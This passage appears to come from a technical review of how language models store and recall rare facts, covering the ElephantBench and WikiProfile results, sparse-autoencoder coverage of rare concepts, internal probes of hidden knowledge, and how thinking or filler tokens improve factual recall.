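| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

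The strongest models almost always gave at least one verified answer in ElephantBench, but this result can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 19% in Head-to-Tail. ElephantBench is probably easier in this respect. Low-quality pages can repeat well-known facts, and the benchmark's questions include Marilyn Monroe's date of death and the death toll of the 1918 flu. Requiring independent support for each answer also removes facts that appear in only one place. The 2% to 3% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how well these models know rarer facts, such as the notice period for tenants in a small city.

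The less common of the two answers is a better test of long-tail knowledge. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a public web collection that supported each answer. When support for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher on a log scale, complete recall was 15 points higher. The same increase for the more common answer was associated with a failure rate 10 points lower and a partial recall rate 14 points higher. These are only correlations, and the collection may differ from any given model's training text.

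Partial recall is not always a fault, because some less common answers are mistakes. For example, one question is when the game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One source gives 14 January 2011 for Europe, while another gives 11 January for "the west". None of the models gave both dates, but a model trained on both might reasonably have left out the vaguer one.

Thinking helped some models give both answers. Complete recall by GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 points higher with thinking than with it turned off or set as low as the software allowed. This suggests that the model had stored some of the answers it otherwise left out. In the smallest Qwen3.5 models, thinking slightly reduced complete recall. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model gave both 1817 and 1818 as possible birth years for Frederick Douglass without thinking, but with thinking it chose 1818 as the accepted year and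 never mentioned 1817.

At least one of the 32 models gave every answer for 81.2% of the questions, but none did for the other 206. ElephantBench can't show whether any model had stored the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues designed their WikiProfile benchmark to answer that kind of question.

### Three questions about a rare concept

Testing a rare concept, such as landlord-tenant law, involves three separate questions: whether the researcher's list of concepts includes it, whether the model's activations have a usable direction for it, and whether an intervention, such as steering along that direction, makes the model write about it. AxBench and the steering tests of the language model Steerling-8B mostly address the last question, and only for concepts already on their lists.

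The first two questions are easy to confuse when using SAEs, because an SAE's features are both a list of concepts and a set of directions. The model may represent landlord-tenant law even if the SAE has no feature for it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, researchers trained three SAEs of different sizes on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which concepts, such as chemical elements, had a feature. Larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

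They also found that, roughly, an SAE had a 50% chance of having a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. The largest SAE had room for 34 million features, but only about 12 million ever became active, so its threshold was a little under 1 in 12 million. By this rule, an SAE would need about 12 billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept a thousand times rarer.

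The frequencies are approximate because the researchers searched for each concept by name. Their count for the element lead, for example, included other uses of the word. The SAEs were also trained on text very similar to the model's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The study therefore can't show whether a feature was missing because the concept was rare in the SAE's training text or in the model's.

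Two recent studies of image models help to distinguish concepts that an SAE has no feature for from concepts that the model has no direction for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found no dedicated feature for birds with purple underparts, and attributed this to the small number of photographs showing them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAE features with an ordinary linear classifier on a small set of everyday images. The classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 at identifying objects from the model's activations, while the best combinations of SAE features scored 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, but its success shows that the activations contained the information. A researcher who can't find a feature for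 a rare concept can therefore still try to build a steering vector from example texts, for instance by taking a difference in means.

Making SAEs bigger is an inefficient way to cover rare concepts. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites earlier work showing that only some of the features in a larger SAE capture new information, while others refine existing features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead trained SAEs on text from a single subject area, where specialist concepts appear more often. These SAEs captured a greater share of the area's rare concepts than SAEs trained on general text.

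Coverage can also vary between SAEs of the same size. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on three language models. Features became substantially more reproducible with more training data, but the SAEs' scores on functional measures followed a different pattern. An SAE that performs well overall may therefore have a feature for a rare concept that a second training run wouldn't find. Researchers should check more than one SAE before concluding that a feature for a rare concept is present or missing.

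### Building the list first

The alternative is to start with a list of concepts and train a model to have a direction for each one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B this way in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their list, Atlas, came from text rather than activations, so it could include concepts that an SAE would miss.

In one study, researchers split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, into 44 million short passages. A language model then tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and style. This produced nearly 14 million different tags, many of them variants of the same idea, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". Only about 1 million tags appeared more than 15 times.

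The researchers grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model then named each remaining cluster. After repeated merging of near-duplicates, the final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 are content concepts, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and matters related to AI alignment.

The early steps were designed to miss as little as possible, but the later ones could easily lose rare concepts. There is roughly one content concept for every 400 tags, and the language model named each cluster from a sample of 50 to 100 tags that favoured the most frequent ones. The process might keep "landlord-tenant law" as a concept but would probably merge a tag for one city's rules on notice periods into it. The list also reflects the documents it came from. For example, science accounts for 38% of the concepts.

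Madsen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to label about 11 billion passages of training text. They chose about 2.9 million passages, aiming for a minimum number of examples of each concept, because a random sample would have contained very few examples of rare concepts. They trained the annotator on about 2.3 million of these passages. Common concepts still appeared tens of thousands of times, so they also gave rare concepts extra weight in training.

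A language model rated how well each assigned concept fitted its passage, from 1 to 5. The annotator's concepts averaged 2.94 on new passages, compared with 3.50 for concepts from the original tags. The annotator's average rose to about 3.3 when each concept counted equally, however rarely the annotator assigned it. This suggests that its rarer choices fitted at least as well as its common ones. But the ratings cover only the concepts the annotator assigned, so they don't measure how often it missed a rare concept.

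## Are the rare facts that prompts miss stored in the model?

Strong models have usually stored the rare facts that prompts miss, at least when those facts appear on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, a benchmark with 2,150 facts and ten questions about each. The best models had stored most of the facts they failed to state. That share depends partly on how the researchers scored the questions, and the result may not hold for facts too obscure for Wikipedia.

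### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

Each fact in WikiProfile links two things in the order a Wikipedia page mentions them. The page on Love and Money, a Scottish band, mentions the band first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, later. A direct question asks for the thing mentioned later, here the bassist. A reverse question asks for the thing mentioned first, here the band that Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

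Two of the ten questions test storage. Both give the model the opening of the page up to the answer, usually about 100 words. In one, the text breaks off at "along with bassist" and the model has to continue it. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question, because chat models don't always continue a text as expected.

Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse. In each pair, one question is worded like the page and the other uses everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

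Each model answered every question eight times. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the replies, and Calderon and colleagues gave each question a score:

g = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

Vague or evasive replies don't count either way. A fact counts as stored if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers ran the recall questions with thinking on and off, but always turned it off for the storage questions. This gives five possible profiles for a fact, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk:

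| Profile | Completes the passage about Oasis | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without storage | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, the model works out an answer that it doesn't seem to have stored. For example, it might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and that new bands often played there. Alternatively, it might have stored the fact in a form that neither storage question brought out.

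Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote the questions. It picked out names, dates and other details from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, choosing ones where the preceding text should allow only one answer without giving it away. Its instructions ruled out details such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", which a model can fill in without knowing anything about Airlink. This produced 33,709 candidates, of which 12,031 passed a second check. The researchers took a balanced sample of 5,000.

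More than half of these failed later checks. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions, or if its direct and reverse questions didn't make a sensible pair. They then read the 237 facts with at least one question that all four leading models failed, and removed 43 as faulty.

### Results without thinking

The table shows the results for nine of the models. The last two columns follow from the study's figures for each profile.

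| Model | Stored | Stored and known | Share of stored facts known | Share of missed facts that are stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 65% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% | 53% |
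| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% | 36% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% | 14% |

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when answering without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro had stored but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. Nearly all the facts that the smallest Gemma model missed were ones it had not stored.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. The share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while the share it had stored but couldn't recall rose from about 13% to 40%. But the larger model had stored far more facts and recalled 47% of them, compared with 6% for the smallest model, so recall also improved a great deal.

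The researchers compared rare facts, the fifth from the least-viewed pages, with popular facts, the fifth from the most-viewed pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. The gap in recall was much larger, as the model recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

Most of the rare facts that Gemini-3-Pro misses are stored in the model. Out of 1,000 rare facts, it has stored 945 and recalls about 598 of those. It therefore misses about 347 facts that it has stored and 55 that it hasn't, so about 86% of its misses are recall failures. For popular facts, the share is 97%, so a missed rare fact is more likely than a missed popular fact to be a storage failure.

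By the same figures, if Gemini-3-Pro stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones but recalled them no better, it would know roughly 32 more facts in every 1,000. If it instead recalled the rare facts it already stores as reliably as it recalls popular ones, it would know roughly 201 more.

Ten of the 13 models had a larger gap in recall than in storage. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which hadn't stored many of the rare facts.

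### The reversal curse

A language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains it to predict the venue from the band, but not the reverse. This is one common explanation for the reversal curse, though Calderon and colleagues also cite work attributing it to the way associations form during training, or to training text that mentions one thing far more often than the other.

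GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reverse questions for 74%. All the other models except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse on reverse questions, even though some of these questions contain an extra clue. For example, many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director.

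In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice results show that models can use the stored fact when they see both names, but not that they can get from "Bobby Paterson" to his band, Love and Money. The options for the reverse question about Paterson include Love and Money, so a model that had learned only the forward direction could check for each band whether Paterson was its bassist. It could also rule out Friends Again, another option, because the question says that the other members came from that band.

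The storage questions have the same answers as the direct questions, so looking only at stored facts might favour the direct questions. Reverse questions were still harder when the researchers repeated the analysis with all the facts, and when they compared questions whose answers were of the same type, such as people or places.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

Requiring one pass out of two for storage but four out of four for knowledge would create a gap even if the model did equally well on all six questions. Suppose it has an independent 80% chance of passing each question. It then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of passing at least one storage question, but only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four recall questions. The model would therefore appear to have serious difficulty recalling facts, even though it is just as likely to pass a recall question as a storage question.

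The calculation assumes that results are independent, but a model that passes one version of a question is more likely to pass another, so it exaggerates a real problem. Calderon and colleagues defend the two definitions by arguing that one good reproduction is enough to show storage, whereas knowledge should survive changes of wording and direction. That is a reasonable account of knowing a fact, but it doesn't establish how often a model fails an ordinary question.

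GPT-5 missed 35% of its stored facts when it had to pass all four questions, but only 17.1% when it had to pass just the two direct ones. The lower figure gives a better idea of how often it fails to recall a stored fact, since about half of the apparent recall problem came from adding the reverse questions.

GPT-5's average failure rate on a single direct question is between about 8.6% and 17.1%. If it never failed both direct questions about the same fact, its failure rates on the two would add up to 17.1%, an average of about 8.6%. If it always failed them together, each rate would be 17.1%.

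If asked one direct question about each of 100 facts, then, GPT-5 would miss about 8 to 16 that it has stored. If it also misses all of the roughly 5 facts it hasn't stored, recall failures still account for most of its wrong answers, between 63% and 78%, compared with 88% under the stricter rule.

The high storage rates don't seem to depend on generous grading. Even at a threshold of 0.99, which a model can meet only if all its gradable replies to a question are correct, the strongest models passed at least one of the two storage questions for nearly all the facts.

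The comparison between rare and popular facts is more sensitive to the scoring. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two questions, an easy test that shrinks differences between the groups. It counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall questions, which magnifies them. If every result were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's figures would imply that it passed each storage question for 77% of rare facts and 93% of popular ones, and each recall question for 89% and 96%. The gap would then be 16 points for storage and only 7 for recall, which reverses the study's finding.

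That case is unrealistic, because the two storage questions share a passage and an answer. At the other extreme, the model would always pass or fail both storage questions together, and likewise both wordings of a recall question, while direct and reverse questions would stay independent. The storage gap would then be the reported 5 points, and the recall gap would be about 12 points in each direction (80% against 92%). This second case is probably closer to the truth, so rare facts seem to be harder to recall, but the 21-point gap overstates how much harder a single question about them is.

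Calderon and colleagues also tested whether wording mattered by comparing questions that followed Wikipedia's wording with questions in everyday language. They found no significant differences in 104 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. But these tests compared overall pass rates, which would be identical if a model missed 100 facts with one wording and a different 100 with the other. Rewording a question might therefore still recover a particular fact.

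### Clues in the passage

The storage questions may also be too easy, because the passage contains clues. The passage about Love and Money gives the band's city, its style of music, the year it formed and three other members' names. A model might use these details to guess the bassist without having stored his name.

The researchers reply that the passage never contains the answer, that they selected facts that were hard to guess, and that turning off thinking limits what a model can work out. The results for the smallest model, Gemma3-1B, support this, since it had the same clues but passed a storage question for only 14% of the facts. But a stronger model could get more out of the clues, so this doesn't show how often Gemini-3-Pro was guessing.

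Even frequent guessing would not change the result much, because the pass rates are so high. If Gemini-3-Pro could correctly guess half of the rare facts it hadn't stored, correcting for guessing would lower its storage rate from 94.5% to 89%. About 73% of its misses on rare facts would be recall failures, instead of 86%. A more direct check would use passages about events after the model's training data ended, since the model could only guess those answers.

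Like Allen-Zhu and Li's models with the invented biographies, a model might be able to finish a Wikipedia paragraph about Love and Money without connecting the band's name directly to Bobby Paterson. WikiProfile would count this as a stored fact and a recall failure, even though there might be no short question that elicits it. This can't be true of all recall failures, because thinking recovers 40% to 65% of them in models trained to think.

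### Facts beyond Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training. They wanted facts that even small models might have stored, so they could measure storage at every size. They suggest that others could use the same automated process on other collections of text, including specialist ones.

So far, the 95% to 98% figures apply only to the kind of facts in WikiProfile. Even the rare ones come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which other websites often copy. The researchers recognise that page views are an imperfect measure of rarity, and they expect a better measure to show stronger trends.

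Recall failures could make up a much smaller share of misses for more obscure facts. If Gemini-3-Pro had stored only half of the facts in some other collection, and recalled the same 63.3% of those, then out of every 100 facts it would miss about 18 that it had stored and 50 that it hadn't. Only 27% of its misses would be recall failures. If it had stored a fifth of the facts, the figure would be 8%. A wrong answer about the notice period for tenants in a small city is therefore much weaker evidence of a recall failure than a wrong answer about a band with its own Wikipedia page.

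### Answers that models rank first but never give

WikiProfile tests storage by changing the prompt. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the right answer in the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Three of the researchers also worked on WikiProfile, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

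They used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which record label represented a musician. They chose these because the answers are specific and hard to guess. The models answered only about 21% of the questions correctly when they always picked the most likely next token.

For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong. The researchers then scored the answers in several ways and measured how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one:

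K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and ties count as failures. K is more informative than a single reply because it shows whether the model can distinguish the right answer from all plausible alternatives.

Three of the scoring methods were external, meaning they used only the model's output probabilities. The simplest was the probability of the model generating the answer, and the second adjusted this for the answer's length. The third, P(True), showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the model saying that it was.

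The internal method was a linear probe that used the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer to estimate the probability that the answer was right.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It is a difficult question because BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for six candidate answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
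| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher generation probability than three of the wrong answers, and "Volvo Buses" has a higher one than none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right.

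The probe had a higher average K than any external method for every model and kind of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, equivalent to an increase from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though that answer never appeared in the samples. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no rewording of the right answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has less than about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, so asking the same question a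 few more times is unlikely to produce it.

This limits the probe's practical use. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the missing right answers to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but this was an oracle test, so that gain isn't achievable in practice.

A large gap in K also doesn't mean that many answers are recoverable. Gemma had the largest gap, but picking its answers with the probe raised its accuracy by only one point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points.

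### Does the probe read knowledge or learn it?

The probe might have learned clues to the right answer that the model doesn't use. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For marriages, they also made sure no couple appeared in training with one partner as the subject and in testing with the other.

They also trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing a correct answer from the model with an incorrect one for each question. If they had instead mixed questions the model could answer with questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to recognise when the model was uncertain, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

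These precautions keep specific facts from leaking into the test, but they may not remove every shortcut. Different musicians can share a record label, so the probe could learn which labels are common. The researchers dropped questions that contained the right answer, but they kept the Volvo B58 question because it didn't contain the full answer, "Volvo Buses". Zhong and colleagues' name classifier relied on clues like these.

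The probe could also have learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. The correct answers used for training matched the database's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled with a lot of randomness, which can produce odd text. Such a preference would have helped in testing too, because the correct answers that the researchers added to the test lists came from the same database. Nothing in the study shows that the probe did this, but a comparison with a classifier given only the text would have helped to rule it out.

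Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They studied the usual setting for such probes, where a model generates an answer and the probe predicts whether it is right. On new material, a simple baseline using ten features of the visible answer text did as well as the probes or better. Unreliable labels could also make a probe look successful when it wasn't.

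Their main experiment avoided these problems by limiting the model's answers to "yes" and "no". They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones in 96% of comparisons.

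Most of this information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the valid conclusion above the invalid one 89% of the time. The model had a strong bias towards "yes", so the difference was smaller but still positive for invalid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe improved the ranking by less than one percentage point over the output scores.

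Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change that order. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with P(True), which is similar to the yes-or-no score in the logic experiment, and the probe still did better. A more serious problem for their result is that the probe may have learned from the answer text. The logic experiment used small models and didn't test rare facts, so it can't show how much of the gap in *Inside-Out* is real.

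Multiple-choice questions show a similar gap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The activations therefore seemed to contain both the right answer and the model's choice, even when they differed. But the probes were trained separately on each benchmark, so the first could have learned some of the benchmark's regularities.

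A probe that predicts a model's correct answers from its activations may only be detecting which questions are easy. One way to check is to train another probe on a second model's activations and see whether it predicts the first model's correct answers just as well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies this test to three sets of factual questions, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and a separate model that only turns text into vectors. In the logic experiment, a probe on a larger model's activations (Phi-3.5) separated valid from invalid conclusions even better than the probe on Qwen's own activations. A probe's success therefore doesn't by itself show that the information is specific to one model.

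Even if the probe in *Inside-Out* reads stored knowledge, a better prompt might still bring it out. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden only if the internal method beats every possible external one, but the researchers could test only three external methods, with one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem accessible only through a model's activations may just need the right context. Placing the *Inside-Out* questions after a relevant passage, as WikiProfile does, would test this. If the model then answered "Volvo Buses", that would show that a prompt can elicit the answer even though the original question did not.

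## How many unrecalled facts can better prompting recover?

When strong models are trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the stored facts they otherwise fail to recall, Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile. Adding only an instruction to think step by step recovers far fewer. Giving the model the first token of the correct answer also corrects many errors, but this requires already knowing the answer.

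### What thinking adds on WikiProfile

The table shows how many of its stored facts a model recalled with and without thinking. The first column of figures and the size of the gains come from Calderon and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from these.

| Stored facts | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking | Share of misses recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
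| Gemini-3-Pro, rare | 63.3% | 83.4% | 55% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, popular | 84.6% | 95.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% | 70% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% | 73% |

Thinking added 20.1 points on Gemini-3-Pro's rare facts and 11.3 on its popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. That is true of the gain in points, but the model had missed more than twice as many rare facts as popular ones, so there was more to recover. Thinking recovered 55% of the missed rare facts, compared with 73% of the missed popular ones.

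Thinking recovered about the same share of GPT-5's misses on reverse questions as on forward ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two directions. So thinking greatly reduces the reversal curse, but missed facts are still harder to recover when they are rare than when they are popular.

These gains are slightly overstated. The study counts a fact as recalled if the model knows it either with or without thinking, so it doesn't subtract the few facts that the model loses when thinking is turned on. A second run without thinking would probably also "recover" some facts, namely those that the model gets right about half the time.

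Smaller and older models benefited less evenly from thinking. It narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts in 8 of the 13 models. The exceptions were GPT-4.1-mini and all four Gemma models, which had not been trained to think. The researchers instead prompted these models to reason step by step.

### Varied guesses, inference or easier recall?

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps with questions like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which, unlike arithmetic, have no steps to work through.

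One possibility is that thinking makes a model's replies more varied, so a correct one turns up by chance more often. Suppose a model names the wrong venue in all eight replies without thinking, but the right one in two out of eight with thinking. At that rate, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once in another eight replies (1 − 0.75⁸), but almost no chance of being right seven times. More variety should therefore raise the number of questions a model gets right occasionally, but not the number it gets right consistently.

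In six Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to think, thinking raised both numbers, so more varied guessing can't be the whole explanation. In three of the Gemma models, the step-by-step prompt raised the first number and lowered the second, as more varied guessing would. GPT-4.1 made modest gains on both. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, in which case a prompt alone won't provide it. Calderon and colleagues are cautious about this because the model families also differ in size and training data.

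Inference is harder to rule out, since a model might work out where Oasis first played from other facts about the band and about Manchester. But thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models had missed and at most 20% of the unstored ones. If thinking worked only by inference, the two rates would be similar.

This favours the third explanation, that thinking makes a stored fact easier to recall. It isn't conclusive, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that hasn't stored a fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The correction for guessing applied earlier to pooled scores gives a rough estimate of the effect. If thinking recovers 50% of stored facts and 15% of unstored ones, and inference works equally well on both, then easier recall recovers (0.5 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 41%, of the stored facts. If inference works better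 on stored facts, the true figure is lower.

A second study also suggests that inference is not the main reason thinking helps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on and off. (Gekhman also led the *Inside-Out* study.) They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult set of factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from simple templates. About 10% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need more than one step. If thinking helped mainly by breaking questions into steps, it should have helped more on these questions, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. There were few such questions, though, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

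### More attempts

Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model, on both sets of questions and at every value of k. The gain often grew with k, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

They conclude that thinking brings out answers that are effectively unreachable without it. This fits with *Inside-Out*, where some right answers never appeared in 1,000 samples taken without thinking. However, more varied guessing would also produce a gap that widens with more attempts. The better evidence against guessing is that thinking also improved accuracy when the model gave only one answer.

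A high pass@100 is also a poor guide to what a user would get. The metric counts a question as solved if any of the hundred answers matches the answer key, but a user would have to pick out the right answer without the key.

### Does it matter what the thinking contains?

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it processes, so thinking gives it more computation before it has to answer. To test whether this extra computation helps regardless of the thinking's content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

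Repeating "Let me think." raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Some of this gain might have come from the switch to thinking mode, if the model had more training in that mode. To check, the researchers also tried writing the phrase only once. Repeating it consistently did better, so the extra tokens did help.

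In one of their examples, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the right year, with thinking. In its thinking, the model had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the repeated filler, but not with a single "Let me think." A one-year difference on a single question could easily be luck, so the averages are more convincing than this example.

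Performance on SimpleQA-Verified improved as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384. No length of filler matched real thinking over many attempts.

On a single answer, filler alone came surprisingly close to ordinary thinking. In a later part of the study, Gekhman and colleagues report average accuracies for ordinary thinking of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, filler produced about three-quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine-tenths on EntityQuestions. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that most of the benefit comes from recalling related facts, but that claim rests mainly on results over many attempts.

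### Recalling related facts first

When Gemini-2.5-Flash thought about these questions, it rarely reasoned step by step. It tended to list candidate answers, describe searches it would run, and recall related facts. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming.

To test this, they used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of thinking, and removed any that only repeated the question or gave its answer. They gave the remaining list back to the model either as part of the prompt with thinking off, or in place of its thinking with thinking on. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of similar length.

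The facts worked better than the meaningless text in both cases. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list of facts worked as well as the full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from the list and gave the model the rest with thinking off. It again answered Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named an earlier king.

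This is a form of recitation, in which a model writes out stored information about a subject before answering. It resembles WikiProfile's storage test, except that the model writes a rough version of the passage itself. That may be why thinking helps with facts that a model associates more strongly with the surrounding text than with a name, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with invented biographies.

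The experiment has a weakness, because the lists could still contain the answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed only statements that linked it to the question, reasoning that a model may mention the right name while recalling other things. But if a list includes the right name, the task becomes partly one of recognition, which is easier than recall. This would still count as elicitation, since the model produced the name itself during thinking, but it would work by narrowing the choice rather than by making the answer easier to recall.

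### False facts along the way

Facts that a model recalls while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues sampled the model's thinking 100 times for each question and checked every fact in the samples using Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search. They discarded samples that contained no facts or whose facts they couldn't verify. A small human review found almost no mistakes in the verdicts.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the samples whose facts were all true, and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

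Difficult questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so these gaps exaggerate the harm a false fact does. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples containing a false fact and ten without one. They plotted each question's success rate with a false fact against its success rate without one and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. If the line passed through zero, a question answered correctly in 70% of samples without a false fact would be answered correctly in about 60% of samples with one.

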